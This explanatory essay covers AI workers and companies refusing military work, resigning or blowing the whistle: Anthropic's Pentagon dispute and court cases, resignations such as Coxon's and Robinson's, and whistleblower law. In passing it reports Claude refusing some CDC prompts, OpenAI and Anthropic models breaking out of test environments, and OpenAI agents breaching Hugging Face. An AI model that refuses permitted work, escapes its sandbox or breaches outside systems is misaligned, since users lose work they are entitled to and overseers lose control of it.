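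At Anthropic, the company itself refused military work, though much less of it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and Anthropic had loosened its rules for them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

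In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Defense Department. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, used records obtained through a lawsuit to describe the military's close ties with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract.

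Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a different reason for each exception. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Improvements in the models could resolve his objection to weapons but would, if anything, strengthen his objection to surveillance.

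Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had plenty of other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that would let the government force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

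A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Congress had created this kind of label to keep out suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

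OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). The company said its contract kept the same two limits while permitting all lawful purposes, and that it would keep control of its technical safeguards. In a leaked memo, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". Sam Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans.

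The two companies disagreed about the purpose of a limit. Anthropic wanted its two limits to apply even to uses the law allowed. A clause that forbids only what the law already forbids gives the public a second promise, but no extra protection if the law is weak or the government interprets it loosely.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his view, such decisions belong to the president and the people who elected him, "not unelected tech executives". His wording aside, the argument is serious because voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out a company's chief executive. People who welcome one company's limits on surveillance might not welcome another company's refusal to support a war that Congress has approved.

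The Pentagon also had practical objections. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to phone the company for permission to make an exception to a red line. An officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to return a call. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines". If a supplier can add conditions once the military depends on its product, the military can't rely on that product in its planning.

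Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and he offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. By his account, Anthropic was claiming only the right any seller has to refuse to sell for certain purposes. The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the two sides were fighting over who had the right to set them.

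"Lawful" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. No American statute bans autonomous weapons outright, the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them, and years of treaty talks have not produced a binding ban. Elected politicians could settle the matter with legislation, which would answer Hegseth's objection better than either company's contract. Until they do, a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" is deferring mostly to the executive branch.

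The Pentagon's case is a good reason for the government to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to keep Anthropic away from other customers. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, argued in the appeals court that if the government didn't trust Claude, it could simply stop using it.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the supply chain statute allows. She blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors. She also said the department was free to choose any AI supplier.

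The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government backed away from this claim in court because Anthropic had no access to models it had already delivered. It instead cited a lack of trust, which it blamed on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

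Lin thought the government had not behaved as though it feared sabotage. Days before applying the label, Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract terms, writing "we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

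The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, a 2018 act on procurement security. In April it had declined to suspend the label during the case because it did not want judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

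Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. The worry has some basis, since Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The monitoring software on the military version could not intervene.

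While both rulings stand, Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies and military contractors can use Claude in their other business, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

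### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon found other suppliers within months. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of its classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven Smart System had switched months earlier, and its users were now trying models from OpenAI and xAI. Maven had continued despite objections from two suppliers, Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026.

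Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He and Michael both had reason to make it sound painless, but the terms of the phase-out partly support them. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months so the military could use it while installing the new models. Anthropic had also promised an orderly handover, so there was less risk of the gap that a sudden withdrawal would leave.

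Smaller companies benefited too. By April, generals and wealthy investors were calling defence startups, according to *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). Michael said the affair showed that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model and should always have several. If the Pentagon follows that policy, the next company to refuse will have less influence than Anthropic had.

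Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, is a partial exception. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government sought out Mythos for its cybersecurity abilities, and the press reported in April that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The government was more willing to overlook the dispute when it wanted something it could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic's lead may not last long, because the best model changes every few months.

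Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned share sale. Anthropic also won public sympathy, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app charts that weekend. It is unclear what the refusal prevented, because nobody outside the government knows whether the Pentagon would have used Claude for either forbidden purpose, or whether it now uses another model for one of them. The dispute made the terms of military AI contracts a subject of public debate, and it probably pushed OpenAI to tighten its wording.

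### Employees of the rival companies

Before the February deadline, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and asked their leaders to unite in refusing the two uses Anthropic had refused. On 27 February, the letter had more than 300 signatures from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI, according to news reports. By 2 March, the total was close to 900, about 800 of them from Google.

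The signers correctly saw that a refusal by Anthropic alone would only have redirected the contract, while a joint refusal by the leading companies would have left the Pentagon with worse models or none. But their letter could not bind anyone. OpenAI made its deal on the day of the deadline, although Altman had told his staff that he shared Anthropic's red lines. Google made its own deal in April.

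On 13 March a group of employees from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington appeals court. More than 30 people, including Jeff Dean, had signed a similar brief in California a few days earlier. They argued that punishing a company for its safety limits would discourage open discussion of AI's risks and weaken the American industry. They added that a department unhappy with Anthropic's terms could have cancelled the contract and bought from a competitor. These employees were in effect defending a rival's right to refuse, at some risk to their standing with their own employers. Lin reached much the same conclusion, but the brief was one of many, and its influence on her cannot be measured.

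Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March over the Pentagon agreement. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She later said her concern was mainly governance, because OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its guardrails. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out both uses, and kept the agreement. Kalinowski's skills were scarce, but OpenAI didn't need a robotics team to supply the Pentagon with language models, so her resignation could embarrass the company without slowing the contract.

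### The union drive at Google DeepMind

A union can let employees refuse military work together without resigning first. In Britain, Google DeepMind staff have tried to organise one through the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Anger about the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza prompted much of the campaign, and Google's Pentagon agreement gave staff another reason to organise. In an earlier vote, a reported 98 percent of the union members who voted supported the drive, but this is weak evidence of how the whole workforce would vote.

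After talks about voluntary recognition failed, the two unions applied on 12 November 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that about 1,000 employees are eligible. John Chadfield, a union officer, said management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

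Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had already resigned in October over the company's current military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

On 1 December, before the ballot, Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the group numbered 1,200. Two organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half would vote. The organisers want a collective agreement that lets employees refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or spy on people.

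Such a right would let an engineer turn down a targeting project and keep the job. By itself it would do little to stop the project, because managers could give the work to a willing colleague or to an office outside Britain. It would have more effect if enough people with the same rare skills used it at once. Winning the ballot would not secure the right, because a British employer that has to recognise a union under the statutory procedure only has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. Google could refuse to discuss anything else.

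## Resigning in public

Employees who would lose their jobs for refusing a project can still quit and tell the public why. Caitlin Kalinowski did this over a single contract. Other researchers have left AI companies over their employers' race to build more capable models.

Quitting costs money, which makes a warning easier to believe. Economists call this a costly signal. Suppose leaving costs an employee c in pay and shares, and the publicity is worth b to any employee who quits. Someone who thinks the work is dangerous also gains v from no longer taking part. An employee who doesn't believe the warning will quit only if b exceeds c, while one who does will quit if b + v exceeds c. A resignation therefore shows who is sincere only when c lies between b and b + v. If a rival offers an equally good job, or publicity is lucrative, c can fall below b, and employees who don't believe the warning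 will also have reason to quit.

Exit also frees the speaker, except where a confidentiality agreement still applies, and costs the company a critic.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He arrived at the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in early 1944. Rotblat later recalled that in March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He published this account four decades later, so the exact words are uncertain. Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, told him that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Rotblat no longer had a reason to stay, and he asked to leave.

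Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he had to answer a file of allegations before they let him go. He also agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland and did not survive the war. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the work. The laboratory employed thousands of people and did not depend on him. His colleagues never heard his argument, so they could not respond to it. In Hirschman's terms, he had chosen exit without voice. The laboratory tested a bomb the following July, and Rotblat learned of Hiroshima from the radio. He later recalled that colleagues who shared his doubts mostly stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, and that some feared for their careers.

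Rotblat's influence came later and took decades of organising. He moved into medical physics, and after the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954, he worked out from the fallout that the weapon was far dirtier than officials had admitted. In 1955 he chaired the press conference at which Bertrand Russell presented the manifesto against nuclear war that Russell and Albert Einstein had signed. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Until 1973, Rotblat ran the conferences that grew out of this meeting. Participants came as individuals and talked in private, so they could try out ideas their governments were not ready to raise, and then brief officials at home.

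Supporters credit Pugwash with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty on missile defences, though governments had their own reasons for signing both. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Leaving Los Alamos gave him moral standing, but he may not have needed that standing to do this work. Victor Weisskopf, who had stayed at the laboratory until the bomb was finished, also attended the first conference.

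### Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, left Google in May 2023 at age 75. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, and added that the company had acted responsibly. He had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. He has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He became one of the most quoted scientists on AI's dangers. Because he had not accused Google of wrongdoing, the company had no allegations to answer, and it continued building models.

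When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control systems smarter than people, with Ilya Sutskever, who left the same week. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team and folded it into its other research. Leike told the remaining staff that he was counting on them to change the culture. Later that month he joined Anthropic, and OpenAI set up a board committee on safety.

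Leike gave up less by changing companies than he would have by leaving the industry, so his move was a weaker signal, though nothing suggests he was insincere. It also left OpenAI without its most senior internal critic on the subject and gave a competitor an experienced research leader.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

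Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and a self-improving system would help to build its own successors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he criticised his two employers for different failings. He said people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

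He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such systems.

Coxon did not disclose any secret documents or accuse anyone of a specific breach. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped his colleagues justify pressing ahead.

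Anthropic's employees get their shares only after six months, and Coxon left after four. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company just as publicly, and he said he was leaving the industry. He gave up a great deal of money and could not have known that the posts would make him famous, so his sincerity is hard to doubt.

The figure MPR News carried, of more than 100 million people reached overnight, is probably too high, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times. The post had more than 115 million views the next day, according to Mills, and 169 million by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026).

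Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models reliably pursue the aims people intend (alignment), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. According to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, he soon qualified this, noting that Anthropic's own risk report gives present models little chance of gaining that kind of power.

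Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, posted a longer explanation in a personal capacity. He wrote that senior employees of AI developers were generally more worried than junior ones, but that they continued partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed less responsible rivals would otherwise win. He said researchers could "nudge" models towards better behaviour but could not robustly align them. The plan, as far as anyone had one, was to make models good enough at alignment research to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Marks said he stayed because he hoped his own research would make extinction less likely.

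These replies were better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed than the resignation was. Any large company will include somebody pessimistic enough to quit, but Hubinger and Marks had good reason to keep quiet, because they held senior positions at a company preparing to sell shares to the public. They are not typical employees, however, since people who worry about extinction are more likely to go into safety research. Hubinger's number was a personal guess about something that has never happened, though not an outlandish one. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question specified losing control of AI.

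The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. Anthropic did not dispute Coxon's account. A spokesperson told CNN that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and had built some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. As paddo observes, the two men agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether a company that accepts them should keep building.

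### How much of the reaction was Coxon's doing

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister urged a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. But much of what people might credit to Coxon had already happened. For example, Amodei had written in June that governments should have the legal power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

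| Date in 2026 | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | Majority opinion turns against data centres | Lichtenberg |
| 10 June | Amodei calls for a legal power to block dangerous AI | Axios |
| July | After OpenAI models escape a test environment, more than 1,100 AI company employees sign a letter asking for tools to pace development | Lichtenberg |
| Summer | Anthropic reports similar break-outs, and both companies pause some evaluations | MPR News |
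| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a significantly more powerful model | Nolan |
| 7 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that AI is advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it | KSL |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Nolan |
| 9–10 September | Anthropic issues its statement and politicians respond | KSL, Lichtenberg |
| By 13 September | Amodei says he mostly agrees with Coxon | paddo |

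Company leaders had asked for restraint before Coxon did. Signers of the July letter included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The companies had also paused some training by then, a pause that Nolan links to the break-outs and to growing concern among staff. But OpenAI had begun training its next model eleven days before Coxon posted.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with uniting three senators, including Cruz, behind one safety bill. This is doubtful, because senators who could announce a bill four days after a social media post had almost certainly been working on it beforehand, and Lichtenberg's account of the political reaction mentions no such bill. Bernie Sanders was also already working on legislation to pause AI development.

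Coxon can more plausibly be credited with prompting the statements that answered him directly. Hubinger, Marks and Amodei would probably not have written what they did that week if he had left quietly, although Marks had already signed the July letter. CNN reported that Coxon's posts drew attention after Hubinger endorsed them, so Hubinger was also responsible for some of their audience.

Coxon's reach needs explaining, because others had said much the same. Leike's posts drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg argues that Coxon found an audience already angry with the industry. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64 percent of respondents did not think it was good to build data centres rapidly, and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity rates.

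Those polls asked about data centres, which people may oppose because of rising electricity bills rather than fear of extinction. To show that Coxon changed minds, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about AI's dangers shortly before and after 8 September. View counts don't measure whether viewers changed their minds. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience does not make him more credible than Sharma.

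Coxon brought a worry that was common inside the companies to a far larger public and prompted senior colleagues to confirm it under their own names. There is no good evidence that his resignation stopped a training run or delayed a release.

### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

Less than a month later, David Robinson announced that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He says he led the writing of the safety reports for the company's major launches. He explained his decision in an essay in *The Atlantic*, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes at length.

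Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases products, looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted AI companies to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with slow planning and enough redundancy that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

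This criticism is easier to check than Coxon's, because outsiders can ask whom OpenAI hires and how it plans its tests. The remedy is less certain to work. NASA had plenty of engineers and formal reviews before the Challenger launch, but the people who made the final decision didn't know about the argument over the seals. Engineers also know far more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about how a general-purpose model might fail.

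J. Nathan Matias (2026) called Robinson one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knew, and wrote that others should take action when such a person decides a problem is too endemic to solve from inside. His inference from the departure is reasonable for people who know Robinson's judgement, but strangers have less basis for it. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, and said the decision to speak out was his alone.

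OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He listed changes including tighter security in test environments, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behaviour during training. These would be natural responses to the summer's break-outs even if Robinson had not resigned. Pusateri did not mention hiring people from aviation or nuclear power. AI executives signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump the week the essay appeared, but given the timing, Robinson probably did not influence it.

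### Staying or leaving

"Perhaps I should have stayed and fought for fundamental shifts", Robinson wrote. But he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had the chance to consider big changes, and he concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside.

People who argue for staying worry about who remains. Gizmodo lists the safety leaders who have left OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), left after Leike. AGI means AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year after Brundage. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Josh Achiam, who had led it, and Johannes Heidecke, who ran several safety teams, announced within days of each other that summer that they were leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo,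 another former employee, had told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized".

A made-up example shows how quickly this can change a workforce. Suppose a company has 100 employees, 20 of them sceptics. Each year, 30 percent of the sceptics and 10 percent of everyone else leave, and 10 percent of the replacements are sceptics. Within three years, the company has fewer than 10 sceptics. To keep all 20, it would have to fill 6 of its 14 vacancies each year with sceptics, which managers who dislike working with them are unlikely to try. Gizmodo's list does not prove that this has happened at OpenAI, because it leaves out the people who joined.

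In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI. He still thought most people who could work at OpenAI should usually do so, because every role, and the care with which someone does it, affects the company's culture.

Critics of staying argue that it lends the company credibility. Respected safety researchers help it recruit and reassure customers and legislators that responsible people are in charge. The belief that a less careful rival would take over can justify staying at almost any company, and if everyone acts on it, no company slows down. Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

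Resigning can also add a competitor to the race that Coxon condemned. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about its approach to safety. Their company gave people like Leike a more cautious employer, but it is now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Whether it is better to resign or stay probably depends on the job. A pretraining researcher mostly makes models more capable and may have little say over safety, so by staying, Coxon would have contributed to what he feared. A safety researcher who leaves may take away the person most likely to find a dangerous fault, yet the departures on Gizmodo's list are all from safety work. Hubinger and Marks stayed and publicly confirmed a departing colleague's warning. This gave the public much of what a resignation would have, while keeping two critics inside Anthropic. But it works only while the employer tolerates it, and junior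 staff have less protection if that tolerance ends.

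## Disclosing dangers, and the law that protects those who do

Jacob Coxon told the public what he feared but disclosed no secret documents. Whistleblowers usually pass on facts their employer has not made public. Investigators can check those facts, but the employer can accuse the whistleblower of breaking a contract or revealing trade secrets. Whistleblowers therefore depend on the law much more than people who resign and give an opinion.

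### From discovery to consequence

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine an AI company that discovers in a routine safety test that its new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple essential infrastructure. Under pressure from its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think attackers can easily get around, misrepresents the test results in public and does nothing more.

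A tester who saw those results might tell a manager first. The manager may know of a safeguard that the tester has missed, or may be the person who wanted the release. If nothing changes, the tester can report to an outside body, such as the state's attorney general. That office has to decide whether the report is credible, obtain the company's records and find someone who understands them. It might then get the company to repair or withdraw the model, but in the meantime the company decides what to do about the tester.

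Beri and Baker looked at how these steps went in 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Many of their figures are ranges. The lower number counts only confirmed cases, and the higher one adds those where the record is unclear.

At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, most of them as mid-level employees or executives. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Half first told someone inside the organisation, and the rest went straight outside. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside, so telling the employer rarely settled the matter in these cases.

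At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers apparently acted at least partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67 percent, most often by harassing them (27–37 percent) or unjustly dismissing them (20–30 percent). Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57 percent and helped those of 17–30 percent. Four people, or 13 percent, tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later exposed. Beri and Baker suggest that some may have gone public for protection, because retaliation is easier to see when the whistleblower's identity is known.

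These figures describe famous people whose reports had some success, so they don't measure how often internal reports work. Anonymous informants seldom become famous, so the 13 percent figure is probably too low. The retaliation figure could be wrong in either direction, because dismissals attract news coverage but people whose employers frighten them into silence don't appear in the news.

The finding about moral motives has some outside support. Beri and Baker cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they stood to receive a share of any money recovered. People have an obvious reason to describe their own motives favorably, however. In the same study, half of the 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

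Most potential disclosures are probably never made. Even the people in Beri and Baker's sample, who did speak up, often had to overcome fear of retaliation (43–83 percent), social pressure (47–77 percent) or doubt that anyone would act (40–83 percent). Colleagues with the same worries but slightly less resolve would have kept quiet. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years.

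Reports can also stall at the investigation stage. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Awards can come years after a tip, so these figures don't give a success rate. But the SEC's whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 employees, so it receives roughly 500 to 830 tips a year per employee.

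### Who uncovers fraud, and what rewards change

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales avoided some of this bias by starting from the frauds instead of the whistleblowers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. Employees had exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In 82 percent of the cases where employees gave their names, they were dismissed, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

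The study also found evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. An American who reports fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. These suits are common in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds but only 14 percent of those in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in other ways. The data also leave out frauds that nobody discovered.

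Money played a part in 27 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, although only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps more than the 10–30 percent the SEC pays, because people in the industry may be giving up lucrative careers. The share has to stay below 100 percent, or a company and an accomplice could break the law, collect a reward larger than the fine and split the profit.

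Rewards for whistleblowers may attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that regulators already discard thousands of useless tips a year, and that companies lose their reason to obey the law only if false accusations often succeed. Payment might also weaken people's moral motives, though experiments on this have given conflicting results.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The terms would have stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of public facts.

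The news outlet Vox reported the terms in May 2024. OpenAI quickly apologised, promised not to enforce them and said it would leave them out of future contracts. Press coverage, rather than a court or regulator, brought about this change. Bullock and Arnold point out that the promise did not change the law that had let OpenAI propose the terms, so other AI companies could still try something similar.

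Lawyers for a group of current and former employees also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke securities law. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from impeding people who want to report securities violations to the agency. Imposing a silencing agreement breaks the rule even if the company never enforces the agreement. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in the 2024 financial year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. But the rule protected safety warnings only indirectly, because it would help an employee who wanted to report that a company had misled investors about a model's dangers, but not one who wanted to report only the dangers.

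In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and threatening people's earned pay or shares over it. They wanted an anonymous way to report concerns to the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, in which employees could speak publicly if they protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

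The California State Assembly soon quoted the letter in an analysis of SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The analysis described the bill as an attempt to strengthen the weak obligations the signers had complained about. The legislature was already considering the bill when the letter appeared, so the letter gave the bill support but did not cause it.

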